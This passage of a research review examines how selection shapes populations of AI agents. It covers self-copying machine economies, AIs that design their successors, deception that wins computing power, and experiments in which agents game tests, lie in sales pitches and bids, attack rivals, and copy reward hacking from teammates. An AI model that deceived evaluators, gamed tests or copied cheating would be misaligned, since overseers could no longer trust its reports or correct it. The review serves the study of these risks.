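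The distribution of errors matters as well as their size. Suppose all errors between −a and a are equally likely. The density then drops from 1/(2a) to zero at the largest error, which breaks the assumption of continuity. The product becomes (1 + δ) × (1 − δ/(2a)), and it never exceeds 1 if a is below one half. With a largest error of 0.1, a variant that makes 1.01 copies is caught 5% of the time, so its numbers shrink by about 4% a generation if people destroy every suspicious batch.

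The proof therefore fails for such errors, but this doesn't show that the efficient economy is stable. The product is only a lower bound on the variant's growth, since people may not destroy everything suspicious. They may even have a financial reason to keep it. If ordinary machines sell for 1, a firm that got a suspicious machine cheaply could run it and sell most of its copies as ordinary ones. For the same reason, the slow growth rates in the table require people to act on the reports, which prices alone may not make them do.

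People could also make better use of the reports by judging copies with identical software together. In the model, a buyer looks only at the report on the machine that made the one for sale. With triangular errors of up to 0.1, the average of 400 reports on machines of the same type has a standard error of about 0.002, so an average of 1.01 copies would stand out clearly. This works only if people know which machines share their software, so records of where each system came from would make monitoring much more effective.

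### What people could do in such an economy

Ely and Szentes prove which equilibria a variant can invade, but they don't model the path from one equilibrium to another. They also assume that machines copy themselves exactly and that people can't modify the software, and both assumptions favour the variant.

People could stop variants from spreading, without having to detect them, by reinstalling the original software on randomly chosen machines each generation. They would need to reset about 9% of machines to stop a variant that grows by 10% a generation, and about 0.5% to stop one that grows by 0.5%. Without monitoring, however, a variant could devote all its output to copies and double every generation, and people would have to reset half of all machines to stop it. They could therefore reset far fewer machines if monitoring already caught the variants that copy themselves most.

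Software that responded to prices or to the presence of inspectors would be harder to control. Ely and Szentes keep h fixed for simplicity and expect more complex strategies would only give variants more ways to invade.

In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen welcomed the model and suggested relaxing some of its assumptions. He thought rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. In the model, total output already rises more and more slowly as machines multiply, because they share a fixed supply of electricity, and this slowdown halts their growth at 3,000. But it doesn't stop the variant from outgrowing ordinary machines before then. Rising costs would protect people only if they were higher for machines that copy themselves too much.

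Cowen again proposed contracts between people and machines. The machines in this model follow a fixed rule, so only a contract with their seller could make a difference. A firm that had to compensate buyers for machines that make too many copies would want to check its stock before selling, and it knows better than the buyers do how many copies its own machine made.

Last, he suggested considering machines that reproduce by taking over other machines instead of by making fewer goods for people. One such variant would make one copy and one consumption good, like everyone else, but would also overwrite the software of one ordinary machine in ten. It would spread at first about as fast as the 1.1 variant, while people still received 1,000 consumption goods. A market can thus select for self-copying without making its customers poorer.

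### AIs that design their successors

Developers usually make each new AI model different from the last. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models systems that design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. In this model, people decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and Harris calls this amount the program's fitness. A program with a fitness of 2 gets enough computing power for two successors. People can refuse to run a design, but they don't control which designs a program proposes.

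When copying is exact, selection raises average fitness or leaves it unchanged, because the only term left in the Price equation is the covariance of fitness with itself, which can't be negative. But when programs design their successors, average fitness can fall, because the second term, for changes between parent and offspring, can be negative and outweigh the first. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs a single successor. If each successor wins half as much computing power as its parent, fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no alternatives.

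What determines long-run success is a program's lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s increases. (Some lines fluctuate so widely that no such value exists, and Harris then uses an upper and a lower exponent.)

Suppose one program has a fitness of 2, but only 40% of its designs work. The working designs are just like it, and people give the others no computing power to make successors. A second program has a fitness of 1.2, but 90% of its designs work. The first program's line of successors starts out larger, with two compared with 1.2, but then shrinks by 20% each generation (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), while the second line grows by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). After ten generations, the second line is about nine times as large.

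A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because everything the descendant's line achieves also counts towards the ancestor's. If all the exponents exist, branches whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually make up a negligible share of the population, however well they are doing now.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a similar gap in experiments with self-improving coding agents, between their scores on coding benchmarks and their potential for self-improvement. As The Decoder explains, an agent that performs well may have weak descendants, while one that looks less capable may start a better line. The paper's system therefore decides which agents to develop further by estimating how well all of their descendants do. It mostly changes the software around a language model, so the result may not carry over to AIs that train entirely new models.

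A trait can therefore spread because it helps later generations. A program that wins no more computing power than its rivals today has a higher exponent if it tends to design successors that win more, an advantage that comparing only current scores would miss.

Harris also finds conditions under which fitness does rise. If there is an upper limit on the fitness that programs can reach, and every program has at least some fixed chance, such as 10%, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, average fitness converges to that limit. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes more copies like itself. In the example above, a locked branch of the first program would double every generation, so the program's unreliable designs would no longer slow the growth of its lineage. Developers do something similar when they keep old versions and return to them if a new one disappoints.

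A weaker rule, which requires only a 10% chance that a successor is at least as fit as its parent, guarantees much less. If the highest reachable fitness is 2, the long-run average growth factor could be as low as 0.2.

### Deception that wins computing power

The locked copies preserve whatever wins computing power, which may not be what people wanted. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real ability and one from deceiving the programs' evaluators. If the two contributions evolve independently, locked copies preserve earlier successes, and fitness has an upper limit, then both rise to their maximum.

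For example, suppose ability can contribute up to 8 units of fitness and deception up to 2. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 8, while an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 10, so the deceptive line grows 25% faster per generation. If the deceptive line starts as 1% of the two lines' combined population, it becomes the majority in about 21 generations.

People control reproduction in this model, so the programs would pass Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication. Deception still spreads, whether or not any program intends it, because it influences which programs people choose to breed.

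The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that ability and deception evolve independently. If a program could gain 2 units from deception only by giving up 3 units of ability, honest programs would have higher fitness and win. Effort that goes into misleading an evaluator might reduce ability in this way. But a more capable program may also be better at deception, which would make the problem worse than in the model.

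Harris's model leaves out communication and alliances between AIs, and designs that combine parts of several earlier systems. Its programs also can't change how they design successors in response to what people or other AIs do. The model is therefore more useful for understanding what rewarding deception leads to than for predicting how quickly or how often that would happen.

### Inspecting software or rewarding results

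Ely and Szentes's analysis suggests making AI more transparent, so that buyers can avoid systems that copy themselves too much. Harris instead suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, and capping how much any program can gain. An automated test would at least not reward a program for impressing a human judge.

If machines in the machine economy make their own copies, people can only weed out the suspicious ones, so a variant benefits from being hard to detect. Suppose instead that people wiped every new machine and installed each type of software in proportion to the consumption goods it had produced. A machine that made 1.01 copies would make only 0.99 consumption goods, so its type would shrink by about 1% a generation. Random measurement errors would help it little because they would cancel out across many machines. Taking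 over the copying may therefore protect people better than inspecting the copies more closely.

The upper limit matters because without one, a new design can receive so much computing power that its successors vastly outnumber all earlier programs, including reliable ones. If 10% of its successors are locked copies and nearly all the rest are failures, almost 90% of the population could be failures at that moment, even though average fitness is rising. Harris adds that high average fitness offers little reassurance if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

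Objective criteria can still be bad ones. Profit is an objective criterion, and it favoured the laptop agent that hid worn batteries. Automated tests also have loopholes. Lo and Zhao report that one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was tested for hallucinated tool use, which means reporting the use of a tool that it never ran. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on. People reading that score would have been misled, even though the agent didn't need to persuade a human judge.

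Such errors can spread quickly once AIs direct their own development. Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of adaptation after the environment changes, starting with one well-adapted agent in 10,000. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the growth lost to outdated behaviour. If agents also pass on what they learn, it takes about 22. If each agent also generates and tests one new variant of itself per generation, it takes about six.

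In their example, a line grows fastest if its members take one action 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Suppose a faulty test rewards a 55–45 split instead. Agents that search for improvements would move towards 55–45 as quickly as they would have moved towards 60–40, and testing more variants would only speed this up. A line that keeps to 60–40 eventually dominates, but it grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. If it began as one in 10,000 of the population, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half.

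People don't always need perfect judgement to keep AI useful. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, each copy of an AI either spends part of its resources on a service to people or puts everything into making more copies. Suppose the service takes 5% of a copy's resources, and people give 10% extra to each copy they believe provides it. By the paper's formula, selection favours a line whose copies all provide the service, as long as people judge correctly at least 75% of the time.

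This is far less demanding than Ely and Szentes's theorem, because the two behaviours are clearly different. A copy that provided 99% of the service would save only 0.05% of its resources, but people would rarely notice the difference. Small departures like this destabilise the efficient machine economy. Rewarding each unit of service delivered would deal with them better than rewarding copies for passing an inspection.

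Where people offer no regular reward and only help AI systems recover from failures, the requirement is stricter. Suppose a failure strikes every copy in a line at once in 2% of generations, and the line can't recover without help. The share of copies that selection favours providing the service then depends on how accurately people direct their help:

| Accuracy of people's judgement | Share of copies providing the service |
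|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 7% |
| Below about 78% | 0% |

Even perfect judgement stops working if the AI can recover well enough by itself. With these numbers, the service disappears once a line's own capacity to recover exceeds about 41% of what people's help provides. A line can cross this threshold without any technical progress, because people can give less help to each copy as the number of copies grows.

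## How can selection be told from luck, and how strong is it in real markets?

An agent may come to own nearly everything in a market without being better than the others. In the yard-sale model, a simple model of trade that physicists and mathematicians have studied since 2002, identical agents make fair bets with one another until one has all the money.

### One owner from fair bets

In *Distributions of money in model markets of economy*, Chakraborti (2002) simulated 1,000 agents that shared 1,000 units of money. In each deal, two randomly chosen agents each stake as much as the poorer one has, and a random draw divides the pot, so neither can expect to gain. An agent that loses everything has to leave because it has nothing left to stake. After 15 million deals, more than 99% of the agents had no money.

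*An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014), by Bruce Boghosian and colleagues, traces the model's name to a popular article by Brian Hayes. Hayes pointed out that rich and poor agents have no strategic reason to avoid each other under this rule. If losers paid a fraction of their own wealth instead, nobody would willingly trade with a poorer agent.

Later versions usually fix the stake at some fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. Suppose the stake is 20% and a fair coin decides who wins it. An agent with $1,000 that always meets richer partners has $960 after one win and one loss, in either order, and about $130 after 50 of each. The agents that staked too much on a biased coin lost money in the same way. In this model, the money goes to richer agents, which risk only a small part of their wealth in each deal.

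This may happen even when the odds favour the poor. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) shows that a very poor agent keeps getting poorer whenever its long-run growth rate, calculated as for the Kelly rule, is negative. If it stakes 20% of its wealth on each deal, it must win more than 55% of its deals to avoid this. If it wins 52%, it gains on average in each deal but still becomes poorer in the long run.

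*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) finds that risk aversion doesn't change an agent's chance of ending up with everything. Fair deals don't change an agent's expected wealth, and each agent ends with either everything or nothing, so its chance of being the final owner must equal its initial share of the wealth. If 100 of 1,000 equally rich agents have an acquisitive habit that leaves their deals fair, there is a 10% chance that the final owner will be one of them.

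One market therefore provides very little evidence about selection, however concentrated it becomes. Twenty separate markets would provide more. By luck alone, five or more of them would end up with an acquisitive owner only about 4% of the time, so ten would be good evidence that acquisitiveness helps.

Evidence that rich agents outgrow poor ones does not distinguish selection from luck. In *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016), Boghosian and colleagues study a version of the model in which the richer agent is more likely to win a trade, much as a large buyer gets better terms. An agent that was lucky early on then has an advantage later, although it has no trait that the others lack.

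Redistribution can stop one agent from ending up with everything, according to *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023), and Chakraborti suggested taxes. An owner of ten laptop agents could take 5% from each account every month and divide the money equally among them. Real trade also differs from the yard-sale model because both sides usually gain. The model is most useful as a baseline for how much concentration to expect without selection.

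### How long luck hides an advantage

Luck can make agents with the same policy unequal in wealth, even if they don't take money from one another. Suppose each agent's wealth grows independently, and the logarithm of its growth varies with a standard deviation of 0.20 (roughly 20%) per period. Random variation accumulates with the square root of time, so after 100 periods the logarithm of wealth has a standard deviation of 0.20 × 10 = 2. An agent one standard deviation above the median then has e², or about 7.4, times the median wealth. In a large population, the richest 1% own about 37% of the wealth.

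Now give one of two agents an advantage of one percentage point per period. After t periods, the advantage adds 0.01t to the logarithm of their wealth ratio, while the typical random gap between them is 0.20 × √(2t). The two are equal when

t = 2 × 0.20² ÷ 0.01² = 800.

The faster agent has a 64% chance of being ahead after 100 periods and an 84% chance after 800, which is about 67 years if periods are monthly. The chance reaches 95% after about 2,200 periods.

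Larger groups make it possible to tell selection from luck sooner, because individual luck averages out. With 100 independent agents of each kind, the advantage in average log wealth matches the typical gap due to luck after eight periods.

Looking only at the winners is a poor way to tell selection from luck. Suppose bold agents have the same median growth as steady ones, but a standard deviation of 30% instead of 20%. After 100 periods, a bold agent is six times as likely as a steady one to be richer than 99% of steady agents. Bold agents are just as overrepresented among the poorest, but many of those will have gone out of business before anyone counts them.

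### Growth or imitation?

Acquisitive agents may become more common because they grow faster, or because owners change their agents' settings. The Price equation separates these effects. Its covariance term measures selection, and its transmission term measures changes within agents or between an agent and its copies. Applying the equation to wealth means weighting each agent by the money it starts with.

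Suppose half the wealth belongs to laptop agents that keep 20% of their profit and grow by 1% a month, and half to agents that keep 80% and grow by 4%. After a year, the agents that keep 80% have 59% of the wealth, which raises the average fraction kept from 50% to 55%. The owners of two in five of the low reinvestors then switch them to 80%, which raises the average by another ten points. The average has risen from 50% to 65%, but only a third of that rise comes from selection.

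The equation also gives the speed of selection when the trait is growth itself. Harris derives a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem in which, if copying is exact, average growth rises each period by the variance of growth divided by its mean. For the two kinds of laptop agent, that is about 0.02 percentage points a month. The theorem applies only to differences that pass to the next period. If luck also makes monthly growth vary by 20%, the variance in actual results is nearly 180 times the variance between the two types, and using the larger figure in the formula would greatly overestimate selection.

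It is just as easy to miss selection when a trait explains little of short-term growth, because the trait can still take over if its advantage lasts. In this example, an agent's type explains only about 0.6% of the variation in a month's growth, yet high reinvestors would go from 1% of all wealth to half in about 13 years.

### Do more productive firms grow faster?

Economists have applied much the same split to firms. An industry's productivity can rise because firms improve (the "within" effect) or because more productive firms gain market share (the "between" effect). In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues measured both effects for 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, the between effect accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the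 United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. A negative figure means that less productive firms gained share.

They also tested the replicator equation's prediction that firms with above-average productivity grow faster. Productivity differences explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in sales growth, depending on the country. Recent changes in productivity accounted for nearly all of this. A firm that becomes 10% more productive sells about 2% more that year, but if it then stays 10% ahead, it grows no faster than its rivals. A lasting productivity advantage therefore doesn't compound as an advantage in reinvestment does. Even the 14–19% may be too high, because a year of lucky sales raises both a firm's growth and its measured output per worker.

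*Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) helps explain why the advantage doesn't compound. The study used data on French and Italian manufacturers with at least 20 employees from about 1990 to 2004. More productive firms had clearly higher profit margins, but firms with higher margins grew only slightly faster. Averaging over four or five years, which should remove much of the luck, made the link between productivity and growth even weaker. In about half of the industries, the link was indistinguishable from zero.

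Bottazzi and colleagues estimate that productivity typically accounts for less than 5% of the variation in annual growth. But they treat the result of their formula as a share of the variation their model explains, when it is already a share of all the variation. Correcting this raises the figure to about 12% on average. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, and the evidence from longer periods is the stronger reason to think selection for productivity is weak.

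The link between profit and growth is the one that fails. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found a similar pattern in tax records, where firms of middling productivity expanded their fixed assets fastest and the most productive expanded more slowly. Many owners of profitable firms apparently don't use the profit to expand, or can't. Competition could therefore select for firms that habitually reinvest, but none of the three studies separates the habit of reinvesting from the opportunity to do so.

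Growth isn't all luck. *The Nature of Firm Growth*, by Pugsley, Sedlacek and Sterk, uses data on all US businesses to estimate that most differences in survival and growth among start-ups come from characteristics present at the beginning, not from later shocks. These characteristics could include ambition, but also a good location or product.

### What the usual measures miss

The link may look weak partly because of how studies measure productivity. Most divide a firm's revenue or value added by its workforce, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose one plant makes 120 crates per worker and sells them at $10 each, while another makes 100 and sells them at $12. Both earn $1,200 per worker and look equally productive.

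Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this by studying industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Physically efficient producers tended to charge less, while producers with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Earlier work had therefore mixed together the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and understated both. Markets select for profit, which can come from high prices as well as low costs. An AI agent that bargains hard could look as productive as one that finds better laptops, so revenue data alone cannot distinguish capture from good trading.

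A firm's success also depends on its suppliers. Mundt, Cantner and colleagues (2021), in *Market Selection in Global Value Chains*, compared 2,408 national industries in 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. Productivity predicted growth better when the measure covered the whole chain of suppliers. They studied industries, not firms, but the same could be true of an AI agent whose results depend on its underlying model, its data and the marketplace it uses.

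### Exit or improvement?

In a recent test among American car dealers, competition made the survivors improve rather than forcing bad firms to close, which is the usual account of selection. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, followed 4,170 dealerships from 2017 to 2019. Each year, dealers could choose between two bonus contracts from the manufacturer. In 20% of cases, dealers who took a contract would have earned more with the other one or with neither. The average mistake cost $18,453 a year.

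Some of these mistakes were bad luck, since dealers had to choose before they knew their sales. But luck can't explain most of the expensive ones. The typical dealer who wrongly chose the smaller bonus lost $50,000 to $60,000, and the choice would have made sense only if the dealer expected sales to fall by more than 27%. Sales fell that much in fewer than 5% of cases.

Dealers in competitive markets made fewer mistakes. One version of the model predicts an error rate of 34% under monopoly and 16% under perfect competition. When Huffman and colleagues left out the 461 dealers that closed during the study, competition's effect on mistakes hardly changed, and they detected no effect of competition on closures. Three years is a short time for bankruptcies to show, and a mistake of this size would rarely close a dealership. Still, in terms of the Price equation, nearly all the measured effect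 of competition was transmission.

Exit matters more in some settings. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) finds that the exit of overstaffed plants accounted for 11% of the rise in labour productivity in China's state-owned sector between 1999 and 2008. *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (2025) finds that during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, new firms were clearly more productive than those that closed, but they were not detectably more productive in the five years before it. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) reports that entry and exit raised productivity in Indonesian manufacturing, while market share among surviving firms shifted towards the less productive ones.

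Selection may also be weakening. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) found that firms in 19 European countries now adjust employment less when their productivity changes, as other researchers had found in the United States.

### Would AI agents be different?

Agents are easy to copy, so profit could turn into growth much more readily than it does among manufacturers, at least until cheap laptops run out. But an owner can change a struggling agent's prompt just as quickly, so improvement speeds up along with selection. The car dealers' example suggests that owners under pressure would often edit their agents before giving up on them. An acquisitive setting could then spread or disappear within weeks without any agent going bankrupt.

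Testing is easier with agents than with firms because a researcher can give two configurations the same listings, budget and seller replies, so that much of the luck affects both equally. If nine-tenths of the variation is common to both, the test needs 80 periods instead of the 800 in the earlier calculation. But it doesn't measure how agents change the market. An agent that bargains hard may do well on recorded listings but, in a real market, drive away sellers it needs the next month.

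Agents that share a model also provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents. With 100 independent agents of each kind, a one-point advantage matched the typical random gap after eight periods. If the luck of any two agents of the same kind has a correlation of 0.1, this takes about 87 periods, and adding more copies barely shortens that time. If a thousand agents on one model all misjudge the same fall in prices, their losses provide little more evidence than one agent's loss would.

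### What a test of deployed agents would need

To show that a market selects for acquisitive agents, researchers would have to measure acquisitiveness before the outcome and separately from it. If they call an agent acquisitive because it became rich, acquisitive agents will always seem to win. Better measures include the share of profit an agent keeps, the computing power it buys beyond what its task needs, how often it recommends its own model, and how much of the gain from a deal it leaves to the other side.

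They would then need records of every agent that started, including those that closed, showing which configuration each one came from. They would have to record deposits and withdrawals separately from trading results, because an owner who adds $5,000 to an account hasn't made the agent any fitter. They would also have to measure growth in wealth separately from growth in the number of copies. For assistants that spend only their users' money, the relevant outcomes are how many people keep them and how much computing power their developers assign to them.

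With such records, the Price equation would show how much of a rise in acquisitiveness came from unequal growth and how much from edited settings. The selection term is the covariance between acquisitiveness and growth. To check it against luck, researchers could shuffle the labels "acquisitive" and "restrained" thousands of times and count how often chance produced a covariance as large. They should shuffle the labels by whole families of copies, since copies of one agent are not independent.

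Even if a trait and growth covary more than luck would explain, the trait may not cause the growth. Suppose a new model forecasts prices better and also bargains harder. Agents that use it will grow, and hard bargaining will spread with them, even if the bargaining itself loses money. Patient owners, who choose low payouts, may also choose better models. Assigning the trait at random removes both problems. Researchers could randomly assign different bargaining instructions or payout rules to agents on the same model, then track their growth under real owners.

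Such a trial would need about 520 independent agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point monthly advantage within a year, at the usual 5% significance level and with the 20% variation assumed above. If researchers could pair agents so that nine-tenths of the luck cancelled out, about 52 pairs would be enough. They would also have to let owners close, edit and copy the agents as usual, because a trait that makes an agent richer stops spreading if the owner dislikes the agent and switches it off.

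## What have experiments with populations of language-model agents found?

Simulations avoid many difficulties of studying deployed agents. A researcher can run the same market ten times, record every bankruptcy, and compare the results with those from a market where survival depends only on luck. No experiment has yet tested whether a market selects for agents that accumulate wealth, but several have measured how competition changes agents' use of computing power, honesty and treatment of rivals.

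### Paying for accuracy, charging for computing

The clearest example of selection comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 20 agents arithmetic problems that each combined two products of five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

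In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Pilgrim and colleagues removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five survivors with the highest average profit and had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not plan how to survive.

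A third condition served as a control. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This shows what rewriting and luck do without selection. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control in their experiment on generosity. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end |
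|---|---|---|---|
| Fined for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The payment rules explain why both markets changed so quickly. In the market with fines, an agent needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average agent lost 215 units a round at first but earned about 70 a round by the end. In the market with charges, an agent must use no more than 100 tokens to break even. The average agent there lost 209 units a round at first and was still losing 60 in the last round, so selection for brevity had probably not finished.

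Accuracy also rose in the control, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The model may tend to write fuller prompts when asked to vary them, which would make agents more careful even without selection for care. Some of the rise from 37% to 94% could therefore come from rewriting. The control may exaggerate this effect, because it replaced two agents a round while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average. Even so, accuracy ended significantly higher with fines than in the control, and significantly lower with charges. Agents in the market with fines used extra tokens, but chance could explain the difference.

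The family trees also show strong selection in the market with charges. In eight of its ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. Agents were replaced at almost the same rate in both conditions, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. On average, the largest family made up 93% of the final population with charges, 47% with fines and 32% in the control.

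### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed when tokens cost money, even though agents weren't paid for wrong answers. This happened because accuracy and token use are correlated. Claude usually solved these problems by writing out the steps, but the prompts that survived in the market with charges told it to skip them (one began "You are a silent calculator").

The selection term of the Price equation shows how this works. Suppose an agent's fitness falls by b for each token it uses, and accuracy has no effect on fitness. If t is token use, z is accuracy and w̄ is average fitness, selection changes average accuracy by

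−b × Cov(t, z)/w̄.

This is negative whenever agents that write more are also more accurate. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation was 0.82.

An acquisitive trait could spread in the same way if it tended to accompany something owners reward. But in this experiment, charging for a resource selected for agents that used less of it. Owners of commercial agents usually pay for computing power too, so this result is evidence against the idea that competition generally favours agents that consume more of it. A laptop agent under the same pressure might stop reading listings carefully, which would save tokens but lead it to buy broken laptops. Its owner would eventually notice the losses, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that useless answers are likely to survive only where nobody checks them.

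They compare the cheap, inaccurate agents to the selfish AIs that Hendrycks describes. The comparison works only for his broad sense of selfishness, since these agents took less than their task needed.

The experiment also couldn't have selected for accumulation. An agent's balance protected it from bankruptcy, but the agent could not spend, invest or trade the money. Every new agent received the same 1,000 units, whatever its parent had. The researchers chose parents by average profit per round, so an old agent with a large balance was no more likely to be chosen than a newer one with the same average.

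### Training models to win audiences

Competition can also change a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write messages like the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons for its choices.

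They tested the trained models against the originals on new products, candidates and news stories, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Win rate against original model | False messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
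| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but false messages became more common in five of the six cases. Most of the increases look smaller in this table than in the paper's abstract because the abstract gives relative changes. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from models trained by different methods.

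Winning and lying are less closely linked than they appear from the average. Qwen's sales barely rose, while its misrepresentations increased by about 40%. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, would help show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from training itself.

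The persuasion carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

In El and Zou's experiment, the audience selected messages, and training turned its choices into lasting changes in the model. No agents went bankrupt or multiplied. They measured sales, votes and engagement, but the models kept none of the proceeds, so the experiment didn't measure resource acquisition. Winning customers with false claims is closer to capture.

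### Bidders that revise their own instructions

An agent can also change by rewriting its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent knew its own costs and weaknesses, but the client saw only what the agents said. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that could check the agents' claims against the facts. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and revised its instructions once.

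The revisions made agents win much more often. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. For Qwen3-Max, the win rate rose from 8% to 44% and the share of deceptive turns from 52% to 68%.

The six models that Ying and colleagues tested made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions even before any revision. Deception then became more frequent, which they describe as its spontaneous emergence. Win rates rose far more than deception did, so the agents may also have learned to write better bids.

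A comparison with agents told to favour honesty doesn't settle the matter. Under this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and made deceptive claims in only about 40% of its turns, fewer than when it revised its instructions freely. Yet it made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 under free revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honest agents need more elaborate rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

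Deceptive strategies also seemed to transfer better to new scenarios. After developing a strategy in one scenario, Gemini and Qwen won all the contracts in nine new ones if they had been encouraged to deceive. Qwen won only two-thirds of them if it had been encouraged to be honest, a difference of about three contracts.

The paper calls deception evolutionarily stable, but the experiment couldn't show this because each agent revised itself only once and none reproduced. Ying and colleagues measured contracts won but didn't let agents accumulate the proceeds.

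### Communities that can share, seize and reproduce

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that gave agents more ways to acquire resources. The main experiments started with 25 GPT-4o agents, which worked in three factories and shared the output. Each agent began with seven to nine units of resources and needed about one a day to stay alive. It could give resources away, attack another agent, propose merging two factories, or invest in creating a new agent that would provide it with an income.

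The rules for attacks made capture attractive. An attack succeeded with probability

1/(1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the attacker's wealth minus the victim's. An agent with nine units therefore had an 88% chance of defeating one with seven. A successful attacker took everything and removed the victim from the community, while a failed attack had no effect, unlike a lost fight in the hawk-dove game. Victims who survived could still retaliate or warn others.

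Zhang and colleagues assigned values to agents through prompts instead of letting the values evolve. The prompts told agents to embrace or reject one of ten values, such as benevolence, tradition or power. Telling every agent to reject benevolence soon caused the population to collapse, and telling every agent to value power kept the population low.

When more agents were prompted to value power, output per agent rose, but cooperation and communication declined. The frequencies of betrayal and deception, which GPT-5 identified from the agents' records, each had a correlation of 0.87 with this prompt. Because the prompts told agents to seek control and dominance, the correlations are better evidence that agents follow such prompts than that they seek power without them. More surprisingly, cooperation was also positively correlated with valuing power, at 0.67, perhaps because agents formed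 alliances to gain control.

Telling agents to reject power didn't reliably protect the community. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many agents the community could lose from its stable size before it would tend to collapse. That number fell from 19 to 11 when half the agents rejected power.

The simulation measured wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. The coefficient fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 as more agents valued tradition. It measures inequality across the whole community, so it doesn't show whether agents with a particular value became richer than the others.

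This simulation had almost everything needed to test selection for capture. Agents could hold wealth, seize it and use it to produce more agents, and some communities mixed agents prompted to value power with agents that had no such prompt. But Zhang and colleagues compared communities with different proportions of each type, and did not track each type's share of wealth within a community. A power-seeking type might gain a larger share even while its community declined, as takers did in the earlier example of random trading.

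### Cheating by imitation

Behaviour can spread through a population even if no agent goes bankrupt, trains or revises its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how they copy cheating from one another. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions told them not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to report any problem they could not solve. An agent cheated if, for instance, its code returned the wrong answer that the test expected.

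Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

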